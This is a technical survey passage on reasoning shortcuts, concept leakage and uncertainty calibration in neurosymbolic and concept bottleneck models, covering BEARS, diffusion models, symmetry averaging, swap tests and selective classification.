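
They then compared the independent network with two other kinds on both tasks. The joint network outputs a probability for each of the four pairs, and the autoregressive network predicts the first digit and then the second given the first. The usual loss rewards only the correct label. The "spread" loss trains the network towards equal probabilities for all pairs that fit the label.

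| Network and loss | Traffic Lights, concept accuracy | Traffic Lights, concept ECE | XOR, concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, usual | 99.9% | 0.002 | 0.55 |
| Joint, usual | 69% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Joint, spread | 76% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Autoregressive, usual | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.55 |
| Autoregressive, spread | 89% | 0.15 | 0.10 |

All five had label accuracy above 99% on both tasks. The independent network with the spread loss is missing from the table because it failed to learn the labels, as the theory predicts for XOR.

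An expressive network is not enough to prevent overconfidence, since the autoregressive network was as overconfident on XOR as the independent one until the loss changed. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that a well-designed autoregressive network can handle both tasks, but theirs used a different loss for each. The loss that reduced its overconfidence on XOR lowered its concept accuracy by 11 points on Traffic Lights, where expressing uncertainty was unnecessary. The sceptics are wrong about tasks with shortcuts, but they have a point that expressing uncertainty can reduce accuracy on tasks without them.

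### How BEARS works

Averaging several networks is a simpler way to escape independence. If one network reads an XOR pair as (0, 1) and another reads it as (1, 0), their average gives 0.5 to each, and the label is still certain. BEARS, short for "be aware of reasoning shortcuts", trains an ensemble of networks to disagree in this way. Marconato and colleagues began with three requirements:

- The model should be accurate and confident on concepts that the labels settle, and have low confidence on those they leave open.
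- Its label accuracy should stay high.
- It should not need expensive concept labels.

The first two requirements lead to an optimisation problem. Let $\Theta^*$ be the set of all networks that predict the labels correctly, $G$ the true concepts and $C$ the predicted ones. The ideal network is the one in $\Theta^*$ with the highest entropy,

$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta^*} H\bigl(p_\theta(C \mid G)\bigr).$$

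Entropy is zero if each true combination always gets the same reading, and highest if the readings are evenly spread. Every network in $\Theta^*$ gets the labels right, so raising the entropy can spread confidence only over readings that fit the labels. Concepts with only one possible reading therefore keep full confidence.

Nobody can solve this problem directly without knowing $G$. Marconato and colleagues therefore proved, under the same two assumptions as in the formal definition, that every distribution that predicts the labels perfectly is a weighted mixture of concept remappings. A large enough ensemble of networks that predict the labels perfectly can reach the maximum entropy. In the worst case, it needs one member per remapping, which is far too many for the driving task. They used 5 members for the digit tasks and 20 for the dashcam images of BDD-OIA, reasoning that a few strongly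 disagreeing networks are enough to show which concepts are ambiguous.

BEARS trains the members one after another. Member $t$ maximises

$$\log p_t(y \mid x) + \gamma_1\, \text{KL}\Bigl(p_t(C \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\tfrac{1}{t}\textstyle\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(C \mid x)\Bigr) + \gamma_2\, H\bigl(p_t(C \mid x)\bigr).$$

The first term rewards correct labels. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new member's concept predictions are from the average of all members so far, including itself. With two members, it is zero when they agree completely and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when both are certain but predict different concepts. The third term rewards uncertainty in a single member's predictions, and Marconato and colleagues switched it off for the digit sums.

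If the weights are too small, all members learn the same shortcut, and if they are too large, the members disagree more but predict the labels less accurately. Marconato and colleagues tuned the weights using label loss and diversity, so this step didn't require concept labels either.

### What BEARS achieved

Marconato and colleagues compared BEARS with four general methods for reducing overconfidence, all applied to DeepProbLog. Monte Carlo dropout averages predictions made with different neurons randomly switched off. The Laplace approximation samples weights from a bell curve around the trained ones. Probabilistic concept bottleneck models predict a bell curve for each concept. A deep ensemble averages separately trained networks but, unlike BEARS, doesn't push them to differ in the concepts they predict. "Unseen pairs" are digit pairs that never occur in training.

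| Method | MNIST-Half, label ECE | MNIST-Half, concept ECE | MNIST-Half, concept ECE on unseen pairs | BDD-OIA, mean concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
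| BEARS | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Dropout and the Laplace approximation hardly helped, probably because they only slightly vary one trained network, and the variants still use any shortcut it learned. BEARS also lowered concept ECE with other predictors, from 0.71 to 0.38 for the Semantic Loss and from 0.70 to 0.36 for Logic Tensor Networks.

The rise in label ECE from 0.02 to 0.09 is less worrying than it looks, because most of the 0.09 must come from underconfidence, which is usually safer than overconfidence. The ensemble's label accuracy was about 99%, so overconfidence could account for at most about 0.01.

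DeepProbLog's concept accuracy was 43%, as expected if it had learned one of the two shortcuts. MNIST-Half contains seven ordered pairs of digits, apparently in equal numbers, and three of them (0 + 0, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0) contain only 0s and 1s. A network that reads every 0 and 1 correctly and misreads every 2, 3 and 4 therefore gets 3/7 of the digits right, or 43%.

A network that is certain of every digit and right about 43% of them has a concept ECE of 0.57, but the published value is 0.69. The published accuracy and ECE therefore cannot both have been calculated in the usual way from the same digit predictions. The ranking of the methods is probably still correct, since the same calculation presumably produced every row, but the absolute ECE values may be unreliable.

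On BDD-OIA, BEARS lowers mean concept ECE from 0.84 to 0.58, which is still very poor. It is also slow to train. On MNIST-Half, one batch took 0.073 seconds for a single BEARS member and 0.011 seconds for plain DeepProbLog, and BEARS needs several members.

### Using doubt to choose what to label

If low confidence identifies the ambiguous concepts, people can use it to choose which concepts to label. Marconato and colleagues tested this on pictures of coloured shapes like those in Kand-Logic. They first labelled the shape and colour of 10 red squares. In each later round, they labelled the shapes and colours of the 10 objects with the highest concept entropy.

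After 50 queries, concept accuracy was above 90% with BEARS. With plain DeepProbLog, it levelled off at about 75%, no better than querying objects at random, because the model's confidence did not indicate which concepts it had predicted incorrectly.

The size of the advantage is harder to interpret. Three shapes and three colours make nine kinds of object, and 50 random objects would almost certainly include all nine if the kinds are about equally common. The networks trained on random choices had probably seen labels for every kind, so a lack of labels alone does not explain why they stopped at 75%. BEARS also used five networks to the other method's one, and some of its lead may come from averaging.

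### Neurosymbolic diffusion models

An ensemble can represent only as many readings as it has members. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a single network that represents dependencies between concepts by filling them in step by step. All concepts start masked. The network predicts them, reveals some, and predicts the rest given those. On an XOR pair, it can pick 0 or 1 for the first digit with equal probability and then pick the opposite for the second. Within each step it still treats the concepts as independent, which keeps the computation manageable.

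Training aims to reconstruct masked concepts, predict the correct label from partly masked ones, and keep the entropy of the concepts high. Van Krieken and colleagues tried measuring entropy over all concept combinations (the unconditional version) and only over those that fit the correct label (the conditional version). The conditional version matches the goal better but needs a compact logical representation of the rule.

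The table compares both with DeepProbLog and with BEARS built on DeepProbLog.

| Task and measure | DeepProbLog | BEARS | Diffusion, unconditional | Diffusion, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half, concept accuracy | 43% | 43% | 79% | 71% |
| MNIST-Half, concept ECE | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| MNIST-Even-Odd, concept accuracy | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 20% |
| MNIST-Even-Odd, concept ECE | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
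| BDD-OIA, concept F1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.19 | – |
| BDD-OIA, concept ECE | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.19 | – |

The BDD-OIA values are far lower than those in the BEARS paper, so the two papers must have calculated them differently, and only comparisons within each table are safe.

The large improvement on digits comes from the conditional entropy term. Without it, the diffusion model was no better calibrated than BEARS on MNIST-Half. On real driving images, BEARS had lower concept ECE, though the diffusion model was slightly better at predicting the actions. The diffusion model scales further, however. In a separate task, it learned the weight for crossing each cell of a 30 × 30 map from shortest paths alone, and predicted the correct path for 97% of maps.

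The conditional version's higher concept accuracy on MNIST-Half is puzzling, because the labels fit all three readings equally well. Choosing among the three at random would get about 62% of digits right on average. The conditional version reached 71%, with a standard deviation of under 2 points between runs, so luck probably doesn't explain the result. Something in the network or its training must favour the correct reading. One possible cause is a bias towards keeping digits distinct, since both shortcuts map two different digits to the same one.

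### Counting the readings that fit

The more meanings a network's outputs could have, the more doubt is justified. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) used a logic solver to list every set of meanings that satisfies a task's constraints. They found two shortcuts for MNIST-Half and 35 for MNIST-Even-Odd, for which Marconato and colleagues had reported 49.

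The even digits occur in the sums 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. If the network reads 6 as $t$, it must read 0 as $6 - t$, 4 as $10 - t$, 8 as $2 + t$ and 2 as $8 - t$. These are all digits only if $t$ is from 1 to 6, which gives six readings. The odd digits also have six readings, so there are 36 combinations, 35 of them wrong. The figure of 49 is 7 × 7, which comes from also allowing $t = 0$, but that would require reading a 4 as "10".

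Each digit has six possible readings, so guessing evenly among them would be right about 17% of the time. The diffusion result, a concept accuracy of 20% with an ECE of 0.03, is therefore close to the best that the labels can support.

Takemura and colleagues also counted the shortcuts that remain if every output must have a different meaning. Under this rule, MNIST-Half has none, because both of its shortcuts merge digits. MNIST-Even-Odd has one, which adds 5 to each digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 0 becomes 5 and 7 becomes 2. Designers can therefore remove many shortcuts by forcing a network to keep its concepts distinct, if they know that all the concepts occur.

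Checking only for swapped pairs, such as pedestrians and red lights, can miss other wrong readings. Takemura and colleagues give an example with three outputs, where each value must be one more than the last and 0 follows 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but shifting all three by the same amount breaks none, so (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) satisfy the rules as well as the correct reading, (0, 1, 2).

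Proving that a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every task. The solver still took less than a second on each of eight rsbench tasks, but it stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts, and both driving tasks reached that limit.

The analysis also gives a lower bound on the number of concept labels needed to rule out every shortcut. If there are $k$ shortcuts and each concept has $r$ possible values, at least $\log_r(k+1)$ labels are necessary, because each label has only $r$ possible outcomes. For MNIST-Even-Odd, $\log_{10} 36$ is 1.56, so at least two labels are needed, and two were enough. MNIST-Half needed one. For BDD-OIA, the repair program had to fix the meanings of all 21 concepts, so it saved no labeling effort. However, the BDD-OIA results come from a few made-up scenes, and a full dataset might rule out more shortcuts.

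### Averaging over symmetries

If the rule is known, it is possible to compute the right amount of doubt without an ensemble. In *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026) start from the relabellings that can be undone and never change the label. These form a group $G$, the symmetries of the rule. Their method takes one trained network and averages its predictions over the group:

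$$\bar{p}(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} p\bigl(g^{-1} \cdot c \mid x\bigr)$$

For XOR, the two operations in $G$ are doing nothing and flipping both bits. If a network gives 0.98 to (0, 1) and 0.02 to (1, 0), averaging over $G$ gives 0.5 to each. The label's probability does not change, because a flip only moves probability between pairs with the same label.

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf tested the method on single digits from 0 to 5. The training labels distinguished only three classes: 0, "1 or 2", and "3, 4 or 5". On the ambiguous digits, the original network had a concept ECE of 0.59, and averaging reduced it to 0.013. Their version of BEARS reached 0.10. A diffusion model reached 0.05 with the same training time as the single network, and 0.02 with ten times as much. The comparison favours averaging because it was given the correct symmetries in advance, while BEARS and the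 diffusion model had to find the ambiguity through training.

Their experiments also show that concept ECE is an informative measure of awareness only alongside label accuracy. A model that has learned nothing can score as well as an aware one. On an XOR task with odd and even digits, an independent network trained with the spread loss gave every concept a probability of 0.5. Its concept ECE was 0.016, almost the same as the averaging method's 0.013, but its label accuracy was 50%. When the researchers wrongly treated 0 as interchangeable with 1 and 2, ECE on the ambiguous digits also stayed below 0.01, while label accuracy fell from 99.6% to 83.5%.

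The other weakness of ECE is that it can be high even when confidence is spread almost ideally. In the same XOR task, 11 of 20 networks had learned the flipped reading. An ensemble of all 20 should give about 0.55 to the wrong reading and 0.45 to the right one, close to the ideal of 0.5 each. But its top answer is then wrong on almost every image, and its measured concept ECE was 0.53. The Brier score would rise only slightly, from 0.25 at an even split to about 0.30. Some of BEARS's remaining concept ECE may have the same cause. If three of its five members had learned one MNIST-Half shortcut and two the other, BEARS would be 60% confident in answers that are always wrong.

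Averaging over symmetries does not address every shortcut, as the work of Takemura and colleagues makes clear. The two MNIST-Half shortcuts merge digits, so they cannot be undone and do not belong to any group of digit relabellings. For that task, the group contains only the relabelling that leaves every digit unchanged, so averaging would leave the network as overconfident as before. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf acknowledge that ensembles and diffusion models can represent uncertainty that their formula cannot, and they have tested the method only on small digit tasks.

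### Awareness does not remove the shortcut

All these methods can lower a model's confidence in concepts it may be confusing, but the model still confuses them. On MNIST-Half, BEARS left concept accuracy at 43% and raised label accuracy on unseen pairs only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A model using either shortcut gets the correct sum for only one of the 18 unseen pairs, 1 + 1, which gives an accuracy of 5.6%.

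Using an ensemble changes how the model fails. Suppose a self-driving ambulance is allowed to cross red lights. If its network mistakes pedestrians for red lights and vice versa, the ambulance will drive on towards a pedestrian. An ensemble that includes both the correct and the swapped interpretation gives a probability of 0.5 to a pedestrian, so any sensible threshold makes the ambulance stop.

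But the same ensemble also assigns a probability of 0.5 to a pedestrian at every red light with an empty road. The vehicle would never cross a red light, so the emergency rule would be useless. The ensemble's uncertainty prevents a dangerous error but makes the vehicle too cautious, and avoiding both problems requires more information about the concepts. In this example, one labelled image of a pedestrian without a red light would be enough to distinguish the two interpretations. Awareness of the ambiguity is most valuable when a few labels can resolve it and the model's uncertainty indicates which ones to get. If nearly every concept needs a label, as in the BDD-OIA analysis, this awareness mostly shows that the task labels were insufficient.

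High confidence also deserves less trust than low confidence. If members of an ensemble agree on the label but disagree about a concept, the labels allow more than one interpretation of that concept. Agreement on the concept doesn't show that the labels allow only one, because all the members may have learned the same wrong interpretation.

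## Concepts learned from concept labels

Concept labels specify meanings that task labels leave ambiguous. A driving network trained on images labelled "pedestrian" and "red light" is penalised if it swaps the two. But even if every image is labelled correctly, a concept prediction may not depend only on the concept. It may also carry information about the task, or depend on something that accompanies the concept in every labelled image.

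### Joint and separate training

A concept bottleneck model consists of a concept detector $g$, which outputs a probability for each concept, and a label predictor $f$, usually a linear function, which computes the task label from those probabilities. In separate training, the detector learns from the concept labels $c$ alone, and the label predictor then learns to compute the task label $y$ from the concepts. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

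$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\bigl(f(g(x)), y\bigr) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}\bigl(g(x), c\bigr).$$

Researchers often choose joint training because it tends to improve task accuracy. But if the weight $\lambda$ is small, the task loss dominates, and the detector may raise its "black wing" output for every crow, even when the wing is hidden, because that helps identify the species.

*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, gives two reasons not to enforce the concept labels as strictly as possible. Some labels are wrong, and a strict detector reproduces their errors. Concepts such as "large" or "damaged" also mean different things in different tasks.

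### Leakage

Leakage is information about the task label that is in the concept predictions but not in the true concepts. Suppose every photograph of a duck or a gull shows wings, and a detector gives "wings" a probability of 0.96 for every duck and 0.99 for every gull. Its predictions are all correct, and if the two birds are equally common, its concept ECE is only 0.025. But the label predictor can use the difference between the two probabilities to distinguish ducks from gulls perfectly.

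Even a perfectly calibrated detector can leak. Suppose wings are present in 60% of blurry forest photographs and 90% of clear beach photographs, and the detector has no other information about the wings. It should output 0.6 for the forest photographs and 0.9 for the beach photographs, so its output also reveals where the photograph was taken. Separate training doesn't prevent this, because the detector needs no task labels to learn these probabilities.

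Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the concept loss. It rewards each unit for containing enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't penalise anything else the unit contains. To measure the excess, they choose a property $N$ that is not among the concepts. They train one classifier to predict $N$ from the true concepts $C$, and another to predict it from $C$ together with the model's internal concept values $Z$. The leakage is the share of uncertainty about $N$ that $Z$ removes:

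$$\frac{H(N \mid C) - H(N \mid C, Z)}{H(N)}$$

The task on Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, was to name an object's shape. A standard bottleneck model predicted every concept correctly, but its concept values also carried information about properties that were not concepts in the model, removing 18% of the uncertainty about the floor and wall colours and 21% about orientation.

One remedy is a hard bottleneck, which passes only yes-or-no answers to the label predictor. On a similar dataset, MPI3D, the standard model identified 99.9% of shapes, while two models with hard bottlenecks identified only 24%. The named concepts contain little information about shape in that task, so most of the standard model's accuracy must have come from leakage.

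Almudévar and colleagues propose a different remedy, which pulls each unit towards one fixed value when its concept is present and another when the concept is absent. With the strongest setting, measured leakage fell to zero on both synthetic datasets, but task accuracy fell to 25% on MPI3D and 30% on Shapes3D. On CUB, the bird dataset, leakage fell only from 3.8% to 2.4%, each with a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

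Concept ECE is nearly the same for models that can leak information through exact probabilities and models that can't. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) reports a concept ECE of 2.4% on CUB for both a standard and a hard bottleneck. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it reports 5.0% for the standard bottleneck and 5.2% for the hard one.

### Confounded concepts

A detector can rely on a shortcut even if it is never trained on task labels. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez give the example of wings that always appear against a blue background. Every "wings" label is correct, but the sky predicts the labels as well as the wings do, and it may be easier to learn. A detector that has learned the sky would assign "wings" a low probability for a bird spreading its wings on grass and a high probability for an empty blue sky. On test images with the same pattern as the training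 data, it could still have a concept ECE of zero.

A 2022 experiment shows how much a concept detector depends on its training data. In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues added grainy noise to CUB photographs and linked its strength to the birds' attributes, so the noise helped identify the species. An ordinary network correctly classified 75.7% of test photographs with the same link, but only 55.8% of clean ones. A concept bottleneck model scored 71.6% and 72.8% respectively, so it did not appear to rely on the noise.

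This result depended on a favourable set-up in which the concept detector had learned from photographs whose noise was unrelated to the bird species. Wang and colleagues then trained the detector on biased photographs too. They had also developed two methods that add a second network to capture useful information outside the named concepts. One fits the errors of the concept-based prediction, and the other penalises reliance on anything except the concepts. Both beat the alternatives on clean photographs, except when the link between noise and species was at its maximum.

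Both methods assume that the concept predictions don't depend on the shortcut. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption without knowing the shortcut. They also tested a realistic shortcut by linking patient sex to fluid in the lungs in a set of chest X-rays. Every method got worse when they reversed the link at test time. But that experiment provides little evidence about named concepts, because its "concepts" were 2,048 internal features of a network that detects enlarged hearts.

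### Swapping detectors between models

If two models have both learned what "red" and "circle" mean, the detector of one should work with the label predictor of the other. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez turned this idea into a test. They train several models independently on the same concepts, then combine detector $b$ with label predictor $a$ and measure the loss of accuracy:

$$h_{b \to a}(x) = f_a\bigl(g_b(x)\bigr), \qquad \Delta_{b \to a} = \text{Acc}_{a \to a} - \text{Acc}_{b \to a}$$

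A large drop suggests that a detector and its own label predictor have learned an encoding specific to that pair, in which the "red" output no longer represents red.

They first used drawings that each showed one shape, described by ten concepts: three shapes, three colours, two sizes and two positions. The task had five classes that depended on shape and colour. They trained five models jointly at each concept weight $\lambda$, which gives 20 mismatched pairs.

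| Concept weight $\lambda$ | Task accuracy, original pairs | Task accuracy, swapped pairs | Agreement with gold concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

With weak concept supervision, task accuracy remained nearly perfect, but the concept outputs no longer matched the concepts they were meant to represent. They agreed with 51.6% of the gold labels, about what coin flips would give. If all shapes, colours, sizes and positions are equally common, a detector that ignores the image and always answers "absent" would do better, agreeing with 60%. Swapped accuracy had a standard deviation of about 24 points across pairs because a few pairs happened to use similar codes.

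To discourage private codes, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez trained one detector with five label predictors at once. Each predictor received the concepts with a random 20% switched off, which kept the five from becoming identical. This training made the detector's outputs easier to exchange, but they still didn't reliably represent their concepts. At $\lambda = 0.1$, swapped accuracy rose from 26% to 49%, while agreement with the gold concepts rose only to 62%, hardly better than always answering "absent". An extra penalty for relying on unreliable concepts raised swapped accuracy to 50.5% but left agreement at 62%.

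On CUB, with $\lambda = 1$, swapping label predictors reduced accuracy very little. Standard joint models identified 70.7% of birds with their own label predictors and 70.2% after a swap. The average drop was also below one percentage point for the two modified training methods. The standard detectors matched 95.7% of the gold concept labels, and all 112 concepts had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on present and absent cases) of at least 0.6.

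A label predictor could also ignore which concepts are present and just count them. To test for this, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez gave the trained label predictors gold concepts scrambled in two ways. One test permuted the concepts, so the value for "black wing" might go to the input for "yellow bill". The other shuffled each concept's values between images, which kept each concept equally common but broke up the combinations of concepts. In both tests, accuracy fell from at least 98% to about 0.5%, the chance level for 200 species.

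The label predictors therefore depended on particular combinations of concepts. But these tests don't show how the detectors process photographs, because gold labels replaced the detectors' outputs. With CUB's species-level labels, the label predictor only has to memorise one pattern per species, which explains the near-perfect accuracy before scrambling.

### What a swap test cannot detect

A swap test measures whether detectors are compatible with one another's label predictors, not whether they detect the named concept. When $g_a(x) = g_b(x)$ for every image, $\Delta_{b \to a}$ is exactly zero, whatever the detectors respond to. For example, if all five detectors recognise wings by the blue sky and give identical outputs, swapping them changes nothing.

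Detectors that learn from the same biased data are likely to share a shortcut. The CUB detectors also had the same architecture and pretrained starting weights. They could all be recognising the species from the bird's head and inferring the colour of a hidden tail from that. The small swap drop and the high agreement with the gold labels are both compatible with this, since those labels describe the species. Saralajew and colleagues found that one model's evidence for body, wing and tail concepts came mostly from the head, which makes the possibility hard to dismiss.

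SUB is a dataset of generated bird images, each with one attribute altered. On these images, a standard concept bottleneck model predicted the species' usual attribute more often than the one shown. Running several independently trained detectors on such images would show whether they make the same mistakes, which could expose a shared shortcut.

### Disagreement as a warning of failure

An ensemble of detectors can also provide a warning for a single image. With $p_{m,k}$ for detector $m$'s probability of concept $k$, $\bar{p}_k$ for the average over $M$ detectors and $H$ for entropy, the total uncertainty splits in two:

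$$H(\bar{p}_k) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_{m,k})}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar{p}_k) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_{m,k})}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the detectors' average uncertainty, which researchers usually interpret as ambiguity in the input. The epistemic part measures how much the detectors' predictions differ, and therefore how much the answer depends on the choice of detector.

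Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez describe a photograph of a Groove-billed Ani, a black bird. Five detectors gave "grey legs" the probabilities 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The average probability, 0.52, has an entropy of 0.69, while the individual detectors have an average entropy of 0.22. The remaining 0.47 comes from disagreement between the detectors. The model mistook the bird for a Shiny Cowbird, another dark species. Replacing the five leg-colour probabilities with their average removed 0.18 of the epistemic uncertainty about the species.

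Across the CUB test set, epistemic uncertainty about the species had a rank correlation of −0.46 with whether the prediction was correct. This is strong enough to help choose photographs for a person to check, but that selection would miss many errors. Disagreement about the concepts had a correlation of 0.93 with disagreement about the species. Like the swap test, however, disagreement does not reveal a shortcut that every detector shares.

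### Uncertainty within a single bottleneck model

The probabilistic concept bottleneck model, or ProbCBM, represents each concept as a bell-shaped distribution over points in an internal space. A wide distribution indicates high uncertainty. The model also outputs a probability that the concept is present, which can conflict with the uncertainty. In one CUB photograph that Penaloza and colleagues examined, ProbCBM gave "white underparts" a probability of 1.00 but an uncertainty of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zooming in on the bird raised the uncertainty to 0.76.

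ProbCBM can also be certain about concepts that are visually unclear. For one photograph, it gave a multicoloured tail a probability of 0.00 and an uncertainty of 0.00, although the gold label marked the tail pattern as present. A standard bottleneck model gave the same concept a probability of 0.50. Penaloza and colleagues also covered random parts of CUB images. The standard model tended to become less certain about concepts it had predicted correctly, while ProbCBM's uncertainty hardly changed.

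These results come from the developers of a competing method, who trained ProbCBM jointly although it is usually trained sequentially. They chose the tail example because the standard model was most uncertain about that concept, which made a contrast more likely. The occlusion test is stronger evidence because it covers many images and concepts.

Their own method, Concept Preference Optimization, usually became much less certain when they hid the bird. But it also lowers confidence when nothing is hidden. During training, it samples an answer from the model's current probability and updates the model only if that answer differs from the label. Suppose a concept is present in a fraction $q$ of images that look alike to the model. According to their formula for the gradient, the updates balance at a probability $p$ where

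$$q(1-p)^2 = (1-q)p^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

If the concept is present in 90% of these images, the model's confidence settles at 0.75, the same value a perfectly calibrated model would give at a temperature of 2. The method's sensitivity to occlusion is useful, but its probabilities need recalibration before anyone can interpret them as frequencies.

### Modelling concepts together

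In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024) model uncertainty about all the concepts jointly. Their network predicts a normal distribution over the concept logits, including how they vary together. If a user corrects "yellow body" from absent to present, the probability of a yellow crown also rises. Starting corrections with the concepts whose probabilities were closest to 0.5 improved species predictions faster than correcting concepts at random, so the probabilities helped identify which corrections were worthwhile.

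Vandenhirtz and colleagues also measured calibration against concept labels. On CUB, concept ECE fell from 2.4% for a hard bottleneck to 1.9% for the version that adapts the correlations to each image. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 4.9% to 2.2%. The CIFAR-10 labels came from CLIP, a pretrained image and text model, so those figures measure how well confidence matches CLIP's answers, which can differ from the labels people would give.

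Park replaces the normal distribution with a set of typical concept profiles, such as "black wings and a black body". The network assigns each profile a probability and predicts the concepts separately within each profile, so correcting one concept shifts probability between profiles. This lowered concept ECE on CUB to 1.1%, compared with 1.8% when Park reran the stochastic model. Five corrections raised species accuracy to 96.9%, versus 87.5% for the stochastic model.

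Much of this improvement could come from recognising species. Park's model had an average log loss of 1.21 for the full set of 112 concept labels, which means it typically assigned a probability of about 30% to the correct combination. A probability that high is plausible only because all photographs of a species share the same labels. The low ECE also depends on these shared labels, and could be much higher if measured against labels made for each image.

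### Separating errors from ambiguity in text

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) presents CREDENCE, a concept bottleneck model for text that estimates epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. Five small concept detectors share one language model. Their lowest and highest probabilities form an interval, and the variance among their probabilities measures epistemic uncertainty. To estimate aleatoric uncertainty, a separate output learns to predict disagreement among human annotators.

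One test of CREDENCE used CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews labelled for food, service, ambiance and noise. Variance among the detectors had a rank correlation of 0.25 to 0.30 with errors in the final sentiment label, depending on the language model. The best comparison method reached 0.20. On a task with 28 emotions, CREDENCE reached only 0.07 to 0.10. These correlations concern errors in the task label, so they don't show whether the variance identifies wrong concept predictions.

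The ambiguity output tracked the annotators much more closely, with a correlation of up to 0.785 on the restaurant reviews. The best comparison method reached 0.356, and CREDENCE fell to the same value when its ambiguity output was not trained. Two ways of training that output without annotator labels reached 0.41 and 0.52, so more than half of the advantage came from the annotator labels.

For the restaurant reviews, the output may also largely detect whether a review mentions a topic, rather than whether annotators disagree about it. Mukherjee and colleagues measured disagreement as the share of annotators who chose "unknown", but annotators who all choose "unknown" because a review doesn't mention noise are in agreement. On the other datasets with several annotators per text, the output's correlation with disagreement was lower, at 0.40 to 0.46 for hate speech and 0.18 to 0.20 for emotions.

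Mukherjee and colleagues also replaced the five most uncertain concepts with gold labels. They report that task accuracy on the restaurant reviews rose 18.7 points when they chose concepts by predicted ambiguity, and 6.4 points when they chose by variance. These figures don't fit the description of the dataset, which has only four concepts. Either rule would replace all four and give the same gain.

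When the detectors mostly agreed, the model was right on 79% of whole reviews with low predicted ambiguity and 86% of those with high predicted ambiguity. When the detectors disagreed, it was right on 57% and 65%, respectively. Errors were therefore more common when the detectors disagreed, but not when predicted ambiguity was high. For example, the model correctly classified the one-word review "Disappointing." as negative, although a reader can't tell whether the food, the service or something else was at fault.

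## Calibration within subgroups and across environments

Many systems use a classifier's confidence to decide which cases to send to a human reviewer. This works if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. But among people for whom a shortcut feature suggests the wrong label, the classifier can be more confident in its errors than in its correct predictions.

### When abstaining lowers accuracy

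A selective classifier answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and abstains otherwise. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) gradually raised the threshold on five datasets with known shortcuts. Besides CelebA and Waterbirds, they used chest X-rays in which support devices correlate with fluid around the lung, online comments in which mentions of Christianity correlate with toxicity (CivilComments), and sentence pairs in which negation words correlate with contradiction (MultiNLI). They defined each group by a combination of label and shortcut, such as blond men in CelebA.

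Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more. For the group with the lowest accuracy, it fell steadily on CelebA, and it rose at some thresholds and fell at others on Waterbirds, the X-rays and the comments. On the sentence pairs, halving coverage raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the second-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin. They measure confidence as half the log odds of the predicted class. The margin equals the confidence when the answer is right and its negative when the answer is wrong. A threshold of $\tau$ removes every answer with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Suppose the margins in each of two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −0.25 for a group that makes up 5% of the images and at 1.5 for the rest. A threshold of 1 corresponds to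 a probability of 0.88 for the predicted class.

| Images | Accuracy, no abstention | Accuracy above the threshold | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group | 40% | 32% | 33% |
| Others | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| All | 91% | 97% | 68% |

In the worst group, the threshold removes a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, even though the overall figures suggest that abstention works well. This happens because most of the group's curve lies on the side of zero where the classifier is wrong. Jones and colleagues proved that for symmetric curves of this general shape, raising the threshold steadily increases accuracy if accuracy starts at 50% or more, and steadily reduces it if accuracy starts lower.

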